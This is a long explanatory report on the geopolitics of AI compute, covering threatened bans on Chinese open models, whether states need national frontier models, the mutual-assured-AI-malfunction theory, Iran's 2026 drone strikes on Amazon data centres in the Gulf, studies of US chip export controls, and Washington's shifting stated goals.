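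The arguments made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia match their commercial interests fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and compete with free models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run both. Singh reports that small American businesses like Chinese models because they are cheap, and that Chinese developers still feared a ban in November. The US government could hardly remove the model files from the internet, but it could make downloading or using them illegal.

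Such a ban would not directly bind a company in Malaysia or France, but it could still affect one that runs Kimi K3 on an American cloud service or downloads models from an American website. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights. China could also cut off the supply of new models by telling its companies to stop publishing them, although everyone would keep the old ones.

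CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order made open models more attractive because no country can suddenly switch them off. This is plausible, but open models were already popular for their low price, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks, so it is hard to separate the two causes. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that chip controls are eroding but suggests formal controls on who may use a running model. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, such controls could only briefly keep a determined state from getting the same capability.

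### Does a state need its own frontier model?

The security case for a national model starts from the low cost of attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, and that a full attempt cost about £65. If defenders need comparable models and a foreign government can withdraw them overnight, a state seems to need one of its own. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, for similar reasons. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis.

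Models become outdated much faster than satellites do. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020. At that rate, a budget that covers a leading training run this year would cover 29% of one next year and 8% the year after. A suitable cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts.

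Matching an existing model takes much less compute than building a leading one. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years a model of the same quality needs an eighth as much. A state that keeps trying can eventually build a model like the leaders' old ones, but by then it could probably download a better one.

A national model would not end a state's dependence on American chips. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. After a cut-off, a state could keep using a model it had trained, but it could also keep using a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

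The protection a defender needs depends on the attacker. Criminals mostly use rented or open-weight models, and a defender with the same open model and well-maintained systems can keep up with them. Many attacks still succeed through old passwords and unpatched software, and much defensive work, such as sorting alerts or reviewing code, does not need the strongest model. Woodward and Rogoyski call an older model "a floor, not parity", and a state has more reason to worry if it expects attacks from the intelligence services of a country with better models.

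But even this state benefits from models it cannot use. When Mythos finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the manufacturer fixes it, a ministry in Warsaw can install the update without access to Mythos. The ministry gets no such help with software that only the Polish government uses.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most states run open or licensed models on domestic machines, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also recommend that these states negotiate for advance notice, published criteria and exemptions for allies. They admit that June 2026 may be an exception, but expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked once. Domestic machines would have kept basic services running that month, but only an agreement with Washington could have kept Mythos available to the foreign organisations using it to look for flaws in their own systems.

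## Attacks on data centres in theory and in the Gulf in 2026

A state that cannot withhold chips or models from a rival may still be able to damage the data centres that run the rival's models. Iran damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. A year earlier, three American authors had argued that fear of sabotage could keep any country from trying to dominate AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

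*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one country is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The country could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to overpower its rivals. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

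Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a state has to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone, rather than threaten to strike back after an attack. For the threat to work, the state must be able to see the project and do it serious damage. Both sides also need a similar idea of what would trigger an attack, and some way to keep the response limited.

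### Whether the threat could work

A large cluster is hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what it is for. A government could also spread a project over several sites, or make its breakthrough with better algorithms instead of more chips. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can spy on each other, and that the threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a data centre without revealing its secrets. The need to negotiate inspections weakens their claim that deterrence can arise without lengthy treaty negotiations.

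A state could build a project underground to protect it from damage. By one estimate, this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the project, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

Quick recovery is a harder problem for the theory. A country that loses a third of its compute in an attack has to increase what remains by half, which takes a little over five months if its clusters grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, as in the earlier example of a chip embargo. If it loses half, it needs about nine months. A country with a lead longer than its recovery time would still be ahead after one attack, so its rivals would have to attack again. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that the standoff may postpone superintelligence, and they do not expect the standoff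 to last for decades.

If a state does not know what would trigger an attack, it could provoke one that neither side wants. Suppose China expects a successful American project to do it 100 units of harm, and retaliation for an attack to do it 20. If an attack were certain to stop the project, China would gain by attacking once it thought the project had more than a 20% chance of success. If Washington believed that China would wait until that chance reached 50%, it might continue the project until the chance was 30% and provoke the attack. If an attack had only an even chance of working, China's threshold would rise to 40%, but Washington would also have to guess the attack's chance of working.

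To keep the conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, build large data centres far from cities and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also prefer cyberattacks to missiles. But a secret cyberattack may not make clear what the attacker will tolerate, because a developer whose training run fails may not know that a rival caused the failure. If the developer does find out, its government may retaliate against something other than a data centre.

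### How a race could invite attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), published three months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, used similar reasoning to argue against an American race to superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its own survival and might attack the project before it was finished.

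The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not recognise the project's importance, but that contradicts the argument for racing. It could try to work in secret, but Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Its rivals might also hold back because they thought they could win, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

An extreme form of the commitment problem could lead a state to attack even a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the state could judge a cyber or conventional attack limited enough to avoid nuclear retaliation, and less dangerous than permanent military inferiority.

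Like *Superintelligence Strategy*, Katzke and Futerman expect governments to consider sabotage, but they disagree with it about whether this produces a stable standoff or a war. Katzke and Futerman think each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the others to race, so they recommend an agreement with checks on compliance. If AI improved military power only gradually, rivals could keep up with projects of their own, and the case for racing or pre-emption would be weaker.

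### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates. A drone strike near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it. Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre, according to *Drone Strikes Hit Amazon's Bahrain Cloud Hub Amid Middle East Conflict*.

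According to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS at first said "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, and confirmed a day later that they were drones. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some cases. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone, which differs slightly from Amazon's account of a nearby strike.

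Each AWS region has at least three separate zones within 100 kilometres of each other, so that services can move if one zone fails. The strikes seriously impaired two of the three Emirati zones at once. Banking, payments, food delivery, ride sharing and business software were disrupted, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, however, describes the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures that caused worldwide outages.

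More attacks followed in Bahrain. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a strike at the start of April, one day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies.

| Date in 2026 | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two data centres | A nearby strike damages one data centre |
| Later in March | Services still disrupted | Drone activity disrupts the region again |
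| April | 37 services disrupted at the end of the month | A second zone fails and the whole region becomes unavailable |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone and keeps working on the other two | AWS gives up on data held only in the region |

On 30 April, during a ceasefire, AWS expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS gave a worse update in September, saying that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ means availability zone), according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027. News reports on the update mention no strikes after April.

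Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. They restored backups or copied data to other regions, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026). But the database company MongoDB warned its users, in *Impaired Cluster Operations*, that data held only in Bahrain could not be recovered for the time being.

An AI developer could protect its weights in the same way, by keeping copies in another country, but it could not copy its chips. If it lost a large training cluster, it would need to find spare capacity on an equally large one, which is much harder than moving a bank's payment system.

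### Iran's reasons and the threat to Stargate

BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that the Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain facility because Amazon supports the American military, and connects this claim with the March strikes. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* places a claim of responsibility days after Iran warned American companies in the Gulf, which fits the April strike better. The Guards may have claimed responsibility for both the March and April attacks.

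Clancy and Naugle report that Iran's list of possible targets included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia alongside arms manufacturers such as Boeing. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the $30 billion cluster that the Emirates had begun building under their chip deal with Washington. It showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location, near an air base that hosts American troops, had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

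Iran did not carry out this threat. *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*, an article in the Iranian state-linked newspaper Tehran Times, later argued that the Emirates had made such projects targets by hosting American forces. Neither the article nor the Guards' explanation gives progress in AI as the reason to attack.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran and the United States have signed but not ratified the treaty, but most governments accept that these rules bind every state. Armed forces may attack only military objectives. A civilian building becomes one if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

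A data centre that serves both a bank and an army can meet this test. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must call off the attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the military advantage. A hospital outage that kills patients counts for far more in this comparison than a failed food delivery. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of civilian data is legally damage.

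*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* notes that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. Amazon's contracts with the military do not make every Amazon building a lawful target, because the legal test applies to each building separately. Destroying a data centre may also bring little military advantage if the military can quickly move its computing elsewhere. Without knowing what ran in the damaged buildings, outsiders cannot say whether Iran could lawfully attack them.

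The United States interprets the rules on military targets more broadly than many other governments do. It considers some economic targets lawful if they help an enemy sustain its war effort, even when they do not contribute directly to the fighting. An enemy could use the same view to justify attacks on American commercial data centres.

These rules apply once an armed conflict has begun. The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may use force to begin with, including on the territory of the Emirates or Bahrain. It permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an imminent one. A training run that might produce a dangerous system in a year's time is not an actual or imminent armed attack, so a physical attack of the kind MAIM allows as a last resort would be very hard to justify in peacetime.

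### What the Emirates and investors did afterwards

The Emirates had planned to put their five-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site. Reuters' sources now expect most of it to consist of data centres spread across the country. The Straits Times reports that officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground sites, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase is to continue with some added protection. G42, which leads the project, says work is progressing as planned.

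Spreading out the campus would limit the damage from any one attack, but it could make the campus less useful for training very large models, which works best when many chips are close together. It would also add power lines and other connections that need protection. At full capacity the campus could consume power equivalent to a quarter of current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). In November the government's head of cyber security said protection had to extend to substations, cable routes and subsea links (Khaleej Times, *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026).

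Investors have not abandoned the Emirates. OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Regional funds were also discussing whether to join a financing round for the company. That money would go from the Gulf to OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of whether foreigners will pay for buildings within range of Iranian drones. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so owners must buy special cover or bear the loss themselves.

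### What a weaker state could do

Iran found an undisclosed construction site and put Amazon's Bahrain region out of service for more than six months. A much weaker state can therefore locate large data centres and damage those within its reach. But most of the compute used to train the strongest American models is in the United States, beyond the range of Iranian drones. A cyberattack could reach it, but the Gulf strikes do not show whether Iran could carry out a damaging one. Physically, Iran mainly threatens the countries that host American companies, and those countries have to weigh the benefits of a data centre against the danger of attracting an attack.

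Iran would find it harder to agree on a trigger with Washington or to limit the American response. In the earlier example, a weaker state might have only a 40% chance of stopping the project and might expect retaliation to do it 60 units of harm. Even if the state were certain that the project would otherwise succeed, attacking would prevent only 40 units of harm on average, so it would be worse off attacking. In March 2026 Iran was already under attack, so striking a data centre added less to its expected punishment than it would have in peacetime.

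The strikes do not show whether threats can deter a bid for AI dominance, because the damaged data centres ran banking and other everyday services and Iran did not demand that anyone stop developing AI. Work on Stargate UAE has continued despite Iran's threat to it, but that threat was part of a war that a ceasefire then interrupted.

The Emirates' new defences may limit what Iran can threaten. Interceptors and thick concrete could stop many drones, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any data centre above ground can survive hypersonic missiles. Such defences would therefore take much more leverage from a state that relies on drones than from a great power.

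## Studies of what chip restrictions have done

Restricting a rival's access to chips is slower and less violent than attacking its data centres, and it is harder to tell whether it has worked. China's compute has kept growing since the United States restricted sales of its best chips to China in October 2022. Nobody can observe how much it would have grown without these controls, so their effect on it cannot be measured directly. Most statistical studies instead measure something narrower, such as share prices, research spending or patents at companies the controls affected, and compare them with those at similar, unaffected companies.

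### The cost to American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) followed American companies whose Chinese customers had been added to the Entity List or one of two similar government lists. In the 20 days after a listing, the customer's American suppliers lost an average of 2.5% of their market value beyond what general market movements would explain. That is $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156. Over the next three years, their revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to exporters of similar size in the same industry.

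The suppliers also gave up business that the rules still allowed. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass goods on. The suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years.

The study covers every industry, and its company accounts end in 2022, so it provides almost no evidence about the chip rules of October 2022. Its main estimates also exclude 17 suppliers whose share prices were hurt more by a later listing than by the first. This exclusion favours cases with clear damage, although Crosignani and colleagues got similar, less precise results when they included the 17.

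The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied only chip companies and found less cause for concern. Its paper *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* took the 30 companies in the main American index of chip shares in September 2024 and used their earnings calls to identify those the controls had affected. In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies spent 68% more on research and development (R&D) than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, affected and unaffected companies had both raised their spending by about 30%.

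The AI boom probably explains most of the difference after 2022. The controls hit companies that supply AI data centres, and those companies also gained most from the rush to build them. Selecting companies from the 2024 index also tends to leave out those that had done badly by then. The figures show that research spending at the leading chip companies did not collapse, but not whether they would have spent even more with full access to Chinese buyers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, expects lost Chinese sales to reduce research budgets, but its *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models future losses rather than measuring actual ones.

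### How Chinese firms responded

The best-designed study of Chinese firms concerns an older rule. In June 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had proposed 77 categories but dropped 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

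The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. The affected firms increased their R&D spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the same goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies, though only from about 0.02 a year per firm to 0.09.

Officials considered military value, the size of American exports and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere when they chose the 18 categories, so the firms that used those goods may have differed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely, they still found a rise in patents, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The affected firms' sales also fell by 3.4% relative to the others, so the extra inventions had not fully made up for the missing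 imports by 2013. Replacing an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is also much harder than replacing most of the goods on the 2007 list.

Studies disagree about how being put on the US Entity List affects firms' patents and research spending. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that Chinese firms produced fewer and weaker patents after they were listed, though the effect was smaller for firms that already had many patents. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared listed firms with similar unlisted ones and found no increase in research spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports increases in both patents and research spending.

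Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They found that sanctions hurt the targeted firms and their customers, while the targets' Chinese suppliers became more productive and inventive. They also studied the broader process of decoupling, in which the two countries' inventors draw less on each other's technology. According to SCCEI's *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation in China*, a Stanford University summary, Chinese firms in fields that decoupled patented more at first but had lower productivity and market value after two to three years, possibly because they spent money reinventing things they could once have bought.

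| Study | Chinese firms covered | Result | Main threat to the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | More patents, probably more R&D | Officials chose which goods escaped |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms on the Entity List | Fewer and weaker patents | Officials chose the firms |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms on the Entity List, 2015–2022 | No rise in R&D | Matching misses hidden differences |
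| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Firms on mainland stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | More patents and R&D | Leaves out private firms such as Huawei |
| Han and colleagues | Firms in decoupling fields | More patents, then lower productivity | Decoupling has many causes |

Most of these studies cover years when the United States was also raising tariffs. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that firms more exposed to the tariffs filed fewer patents. A study that does not separate the two policies could attribute damage from tariffs to the Entity List. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because a firm can file more of them without making a better chip.

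The evidence that Chinese suppliers gained is more consistent. Crosignani and colleagues found that targeted Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Investors seem to have expected this shift. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that after a Chinese firm was added to the Entity List, its American suppliers' shares fell by 2.93% and its Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.48%, relative to the market.

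### What China can make for itself

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share quickly since 2022. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell put Chinese firms' share of the country's chipmaking equipment market at 10–15% before the controls. It rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. The share reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip.

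These shares include equipment for older chips, where much of the progress has been made. China still cannot mass-produce chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC introduced in 2018. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, partly from components of old ASML machines, but it is a prototype and far from ready for mass production. Chinese producers met about 30% of domestic demand for chips of all kinds in 2025, against a target of 70%.

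A high domestic share of AI chip sales can also mislead. CSIS cites a TrendForce forecast that Chinese companies would take 50% of their home market in 2026. TrendForce later raised the forecast to nearly 90%, but Beijing's limits on H200 imports increase the domestic share even if Chinese factories make no more chips.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. According to CEPA, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The market count in Tom's Hardware put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 812,000 AI chips, about four times Kessler's maximum. The larger number may include weaker models and chips from stock, and Kessler had a reason to make the controls look effective. Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Other Chinese companies are adding to the supply,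 and Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of a chip it compares to Nvidia's H20.

China remains far behind in both the quality and volume of its AI chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) ranks Huawei's 910C as the best Chinese AI chip but below Nvidia's top designs. Chinese memory makers were producing HBM2, an old generation of high-bandwidth memory, and planned to ship the newer HBM3 by 2026. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, already used HBM3. Even the Institute for Progress's higher forecast puts Huawei's 2026 output at about 2% of American output.

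Chinese developers also complain of shortages. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, reports in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Chinese technology founders have named export controls as the main obstacle to growth, ahead of a lack of money or engineers. The paper does not quote them, and founders who trail their American competitors have an obvious reason to blame a shortage of chips. The tripling of H200 server prices in China is better evidence, although Beijing's import limits added to the scarcity.

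### Did the controls backfire?

Critics say the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it had lacked. The government has supported the industry with an estimated $150 billion since 2014, but Chinese buyers preferred better foreign products. Once they feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had a reason to accept weaker Chinese tools and chips, and their orders gave Chinese producers money and experience. CSIS therefore credits the controls with achieving something that decades of industrial policy had not.

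Defenders of the controls reply that China had decided to replace American chips long before 2022. FDD points to the state investment fund of 2014 and the industrial plan Made in China 2025, and argues that the controls made both harder to carry out by withholding lithography machines, memory and design software. According to another CSIS paper, described in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024), selling freely would not have stopped the programme, just as China would take apart and copy American nuclear submarines if the United States sold them.

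Both sides can accept that the programme began in 2014, but they disagree about what was limiting it. The controls helped Chinese producers if they mainly lacked customers, but slowed them down if they mainly lacked foreign machines and know-how. The answer may differ between etching tools, which Chinese firms could already make, and advanced lithography machines, which they could not.

The controls can speed up China's chip industry and still leave China with less compute for years. Suppose that China gets 100 units of new compute a year, 10 of them from its own factories, and that both amounts would double every year without controls. Controls then end all imports, but Chinese factories respond by tripling their output every year.

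| Years after the cut-off | China's total supply without controls | Chinese output without controls | Chinese output with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 | 90 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 160 | 810 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 640 | 7,290 |

After two years, Chinese factories make more than twice as much as they would have without controls, but the country gets less than a quarter as much new compute. It takes about 5.7 years to catch up. If the controls raised Chinese output growth to only a factor of 2.5 a year, catching up would take more than ten years. In practice, some chips get past the controls, which reduces the loss but also weakens the pressure to buy Chinese chips.

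Critics of the controls who cite Chinese toolmakers' market share and defenders who cite the shortage of compute may therefore both have their facts right. Whether the controls were worth it depends partly on the time frame. A government that expects AI to decide the rivalry within five years will care most about the early rows of the table, while one that expects a longer contest will care more about the last row.

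The jump in the equipment share after 2022 supports the critics, but there is no comparison group. Tools take years to develop, so some of the money spent since 2014 might have produced results around then even without the controls. Researchers could test this using the method of the 2007 study. They would need yearly market shares since 2014 for each type of tool, both those that the United States restricted and those that it did not. If the controls sped up substitution, the Chinese share should have risen faster for restricted tools after 2022, provided that both groups of tools were about equally hard to make. Other industries in Made in China 2025 that faced no American controls could serve as a second comparison.

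Even with market shares, researchers could not tell whether the substitutes are any good. They would need to know how many advanced wafers Chinese factories process and what fraction of the chips on them work, which the companies keep secret. Purchasing records could show whether buyers switched because they feared American rules or because Beijing ordered them to. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China to the scientific work they probably drew on, by country. A sudden drop in reliance on American science after 2022 would fit the critics' account better than a steady decline that began earlier, but a factory can still need American machines long after its engineers stop relying on American research.

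Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that loosening the controls would no longer stop China from replacing American chips. Defenders of the controls can take this as proof that China was always going to do so, and critics can answer that Beijing learned from four years of controls not to rely on American chips.

Export restrictions can also speed up substitution without ending dependence. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that after China cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010, companies elsewhere developed new supplies and technology. Fifteen years later, American factories still ran short of rare-earth magnets within weeks of China's new controls.

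### Better algorithms and the value of compute

Some researchers doubt that chip restrictions slow AI development. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on Nvidia's H20 chips. Tencent used a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text, used lower-precision arithmetic, and split the model efficiently across many chips. DeepSeek reportedly used similar methods to train its models on a few thousand H800s.

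These cases show that good engineers can do a lot with restricted hardware. But both companies used American chips designed to stay just within the rules, which is also evidence that the limits were loose. The cases do not show how well the companies would have done with only Huawei's chips, or how much better they would have done with Nvidia's best.

The usual reply is that better methods help whoever has more compute at least as much. What matters for training is effective compute:

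effective compute = compute × efficiency of the methods

If one country has ten times as much compute as another and both double their efficiency, the ratio is still ten to one. The weaker country narrows the ratio only if it finds better methods and keeps them to itself. Chinese developers who publish their methods give them to American competitors too.

However, more efficient algorithms shorten the delay before the weaker country can do what the stronger one did first. Suppose both countries' clusters grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. With fixed methods, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach any given level about 30 months later. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed every eight months, effective compute grows about sevenfold a year and the delay falls to 14 months, though the leader still has ten times as much compute.

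By the same calculation, the actual four-to-seven-month lag of Chinese open models would correspond to a compute ratio of only two or three to one. The gap in national totals is much larger. This may be because Chinese developers concentrate their chips on training, because they rent and smuggle more chips than the totals capture, or because they learn from American models.

For many weapons, neither the ratio nor the delay matters much. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) report that Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on processors with roughly a fourteenth of an H200's power. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. A country can build such systems with data and hardware that chip controls barely restrict.

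Large amounts of compute matter more for general-purpose AI. CEPA reports that demand for AI computing has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than efficiency has improved. Even a country with equally good models needs chips to run them for millions of users, so a shortage can limit how widely it uses AI.

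## What governments say is at stake

Since 2022, American officials have given several accounts of what chip controls were meant to protect, and whether the controls have worked depends partly on which account is used. China and the countries that host data centres describe other losses. All these statements are hard to trust, because officials also use them to bargain with each other and to please audiences at home.

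### From weapons to dominance

The US Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and human rights reasons for its October 2022 export controls. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. It also noted that Beijing intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Bureau did not list keeping American companies ahead as a reason, but this is weak evidence about motives because it has to justify its controls on national security and foreign policy grounds.

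Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a larger goal in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022). The United States had previously aimed only to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, he said, but it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced chips. The change matters for bargaining because a government that is three generations ahead and wants to be two ahead can sell a chip and still meet its goal, while one that wants the largest possible lead loses something with every sale that helps the buyer catch up.

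In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The government's website for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically. Building that ecosystem is a reason to sell chips abroad, and CNAS described the plan as a shift from mainly restricting American technology to promoting it. Two officials who both want American dominance could therefore disagree about whether to sell chips to China.

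### The split in Washington

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has argued both for selling AI chips to China and for restricting sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. Bessent defended the deal as a way for American taxpayers to benefit, according to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Tech 'Piggybacking' From US, Says Treasury Secretary Bessent*. The Greek financial site Euro2day reports that he played down security worries about the H20 and said selling it would make Nvidia the standard for Chinese technology. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, was more guarded about the H200 in November 2025. O Povo's *Decisão sobre venda de chips da Nvidia à China* (2025) reports that he presented the choice as letting China use American technology or competing with it separately, and said his department would carry out whatever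 Trump decided.

A year later Bessent was the leading advocate of tighter controls. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. Yet eleven months earlier Trump had approved sales of the H200, which has more memory than the H100. A cabinet member's account of the president's policy is therefore not a reliable guide to it. Bessent had not necessarily changed his mind, because the H20 he defended in 2025 is a much slower processor than the H100.

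Lutnick was more worried about losing the trade truce. Axios, citing unnamed senior officials, reported that he warned Trump tighter controls risked a trade war (as relayed by Hindustan Times, *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*). Trump had reportedly approved action against chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, while the Commerce Department held back. The officials may have wanted to damage Lutnick, and his department denies that Bessent confronted him. But WilmerHale sees the same split in the department's announcement, in which it credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule.

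On the day his officials released the rule, Trump told reporters that one view was that "you don't want to insult China", and that he could not call either view wrong. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) pairs this remark with his September speech to the United Nations, in which he said that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". If he meant that literally, insulting China should hardly have mattered to him. He may have been exaggerating, or he may think the American lead is large enough to survive some leakage. The day after his remark about insulting China, he said the United States was ahead "by quite a bit".

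### Held by the throat

Chinese officials and commentators often describe dependence on foreign technology as *kǎ bózi* (卡脖子, "to seize someone by the throat"). Tiffert's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* connects the phrase with the "century of humiliation", when technological weakness left China open to repeated foreign invasion. People who share this view see a refused export licence as another attempt by a foreign power to keep China down, so they care less about the sale of a particular chip than about who can refuse it.

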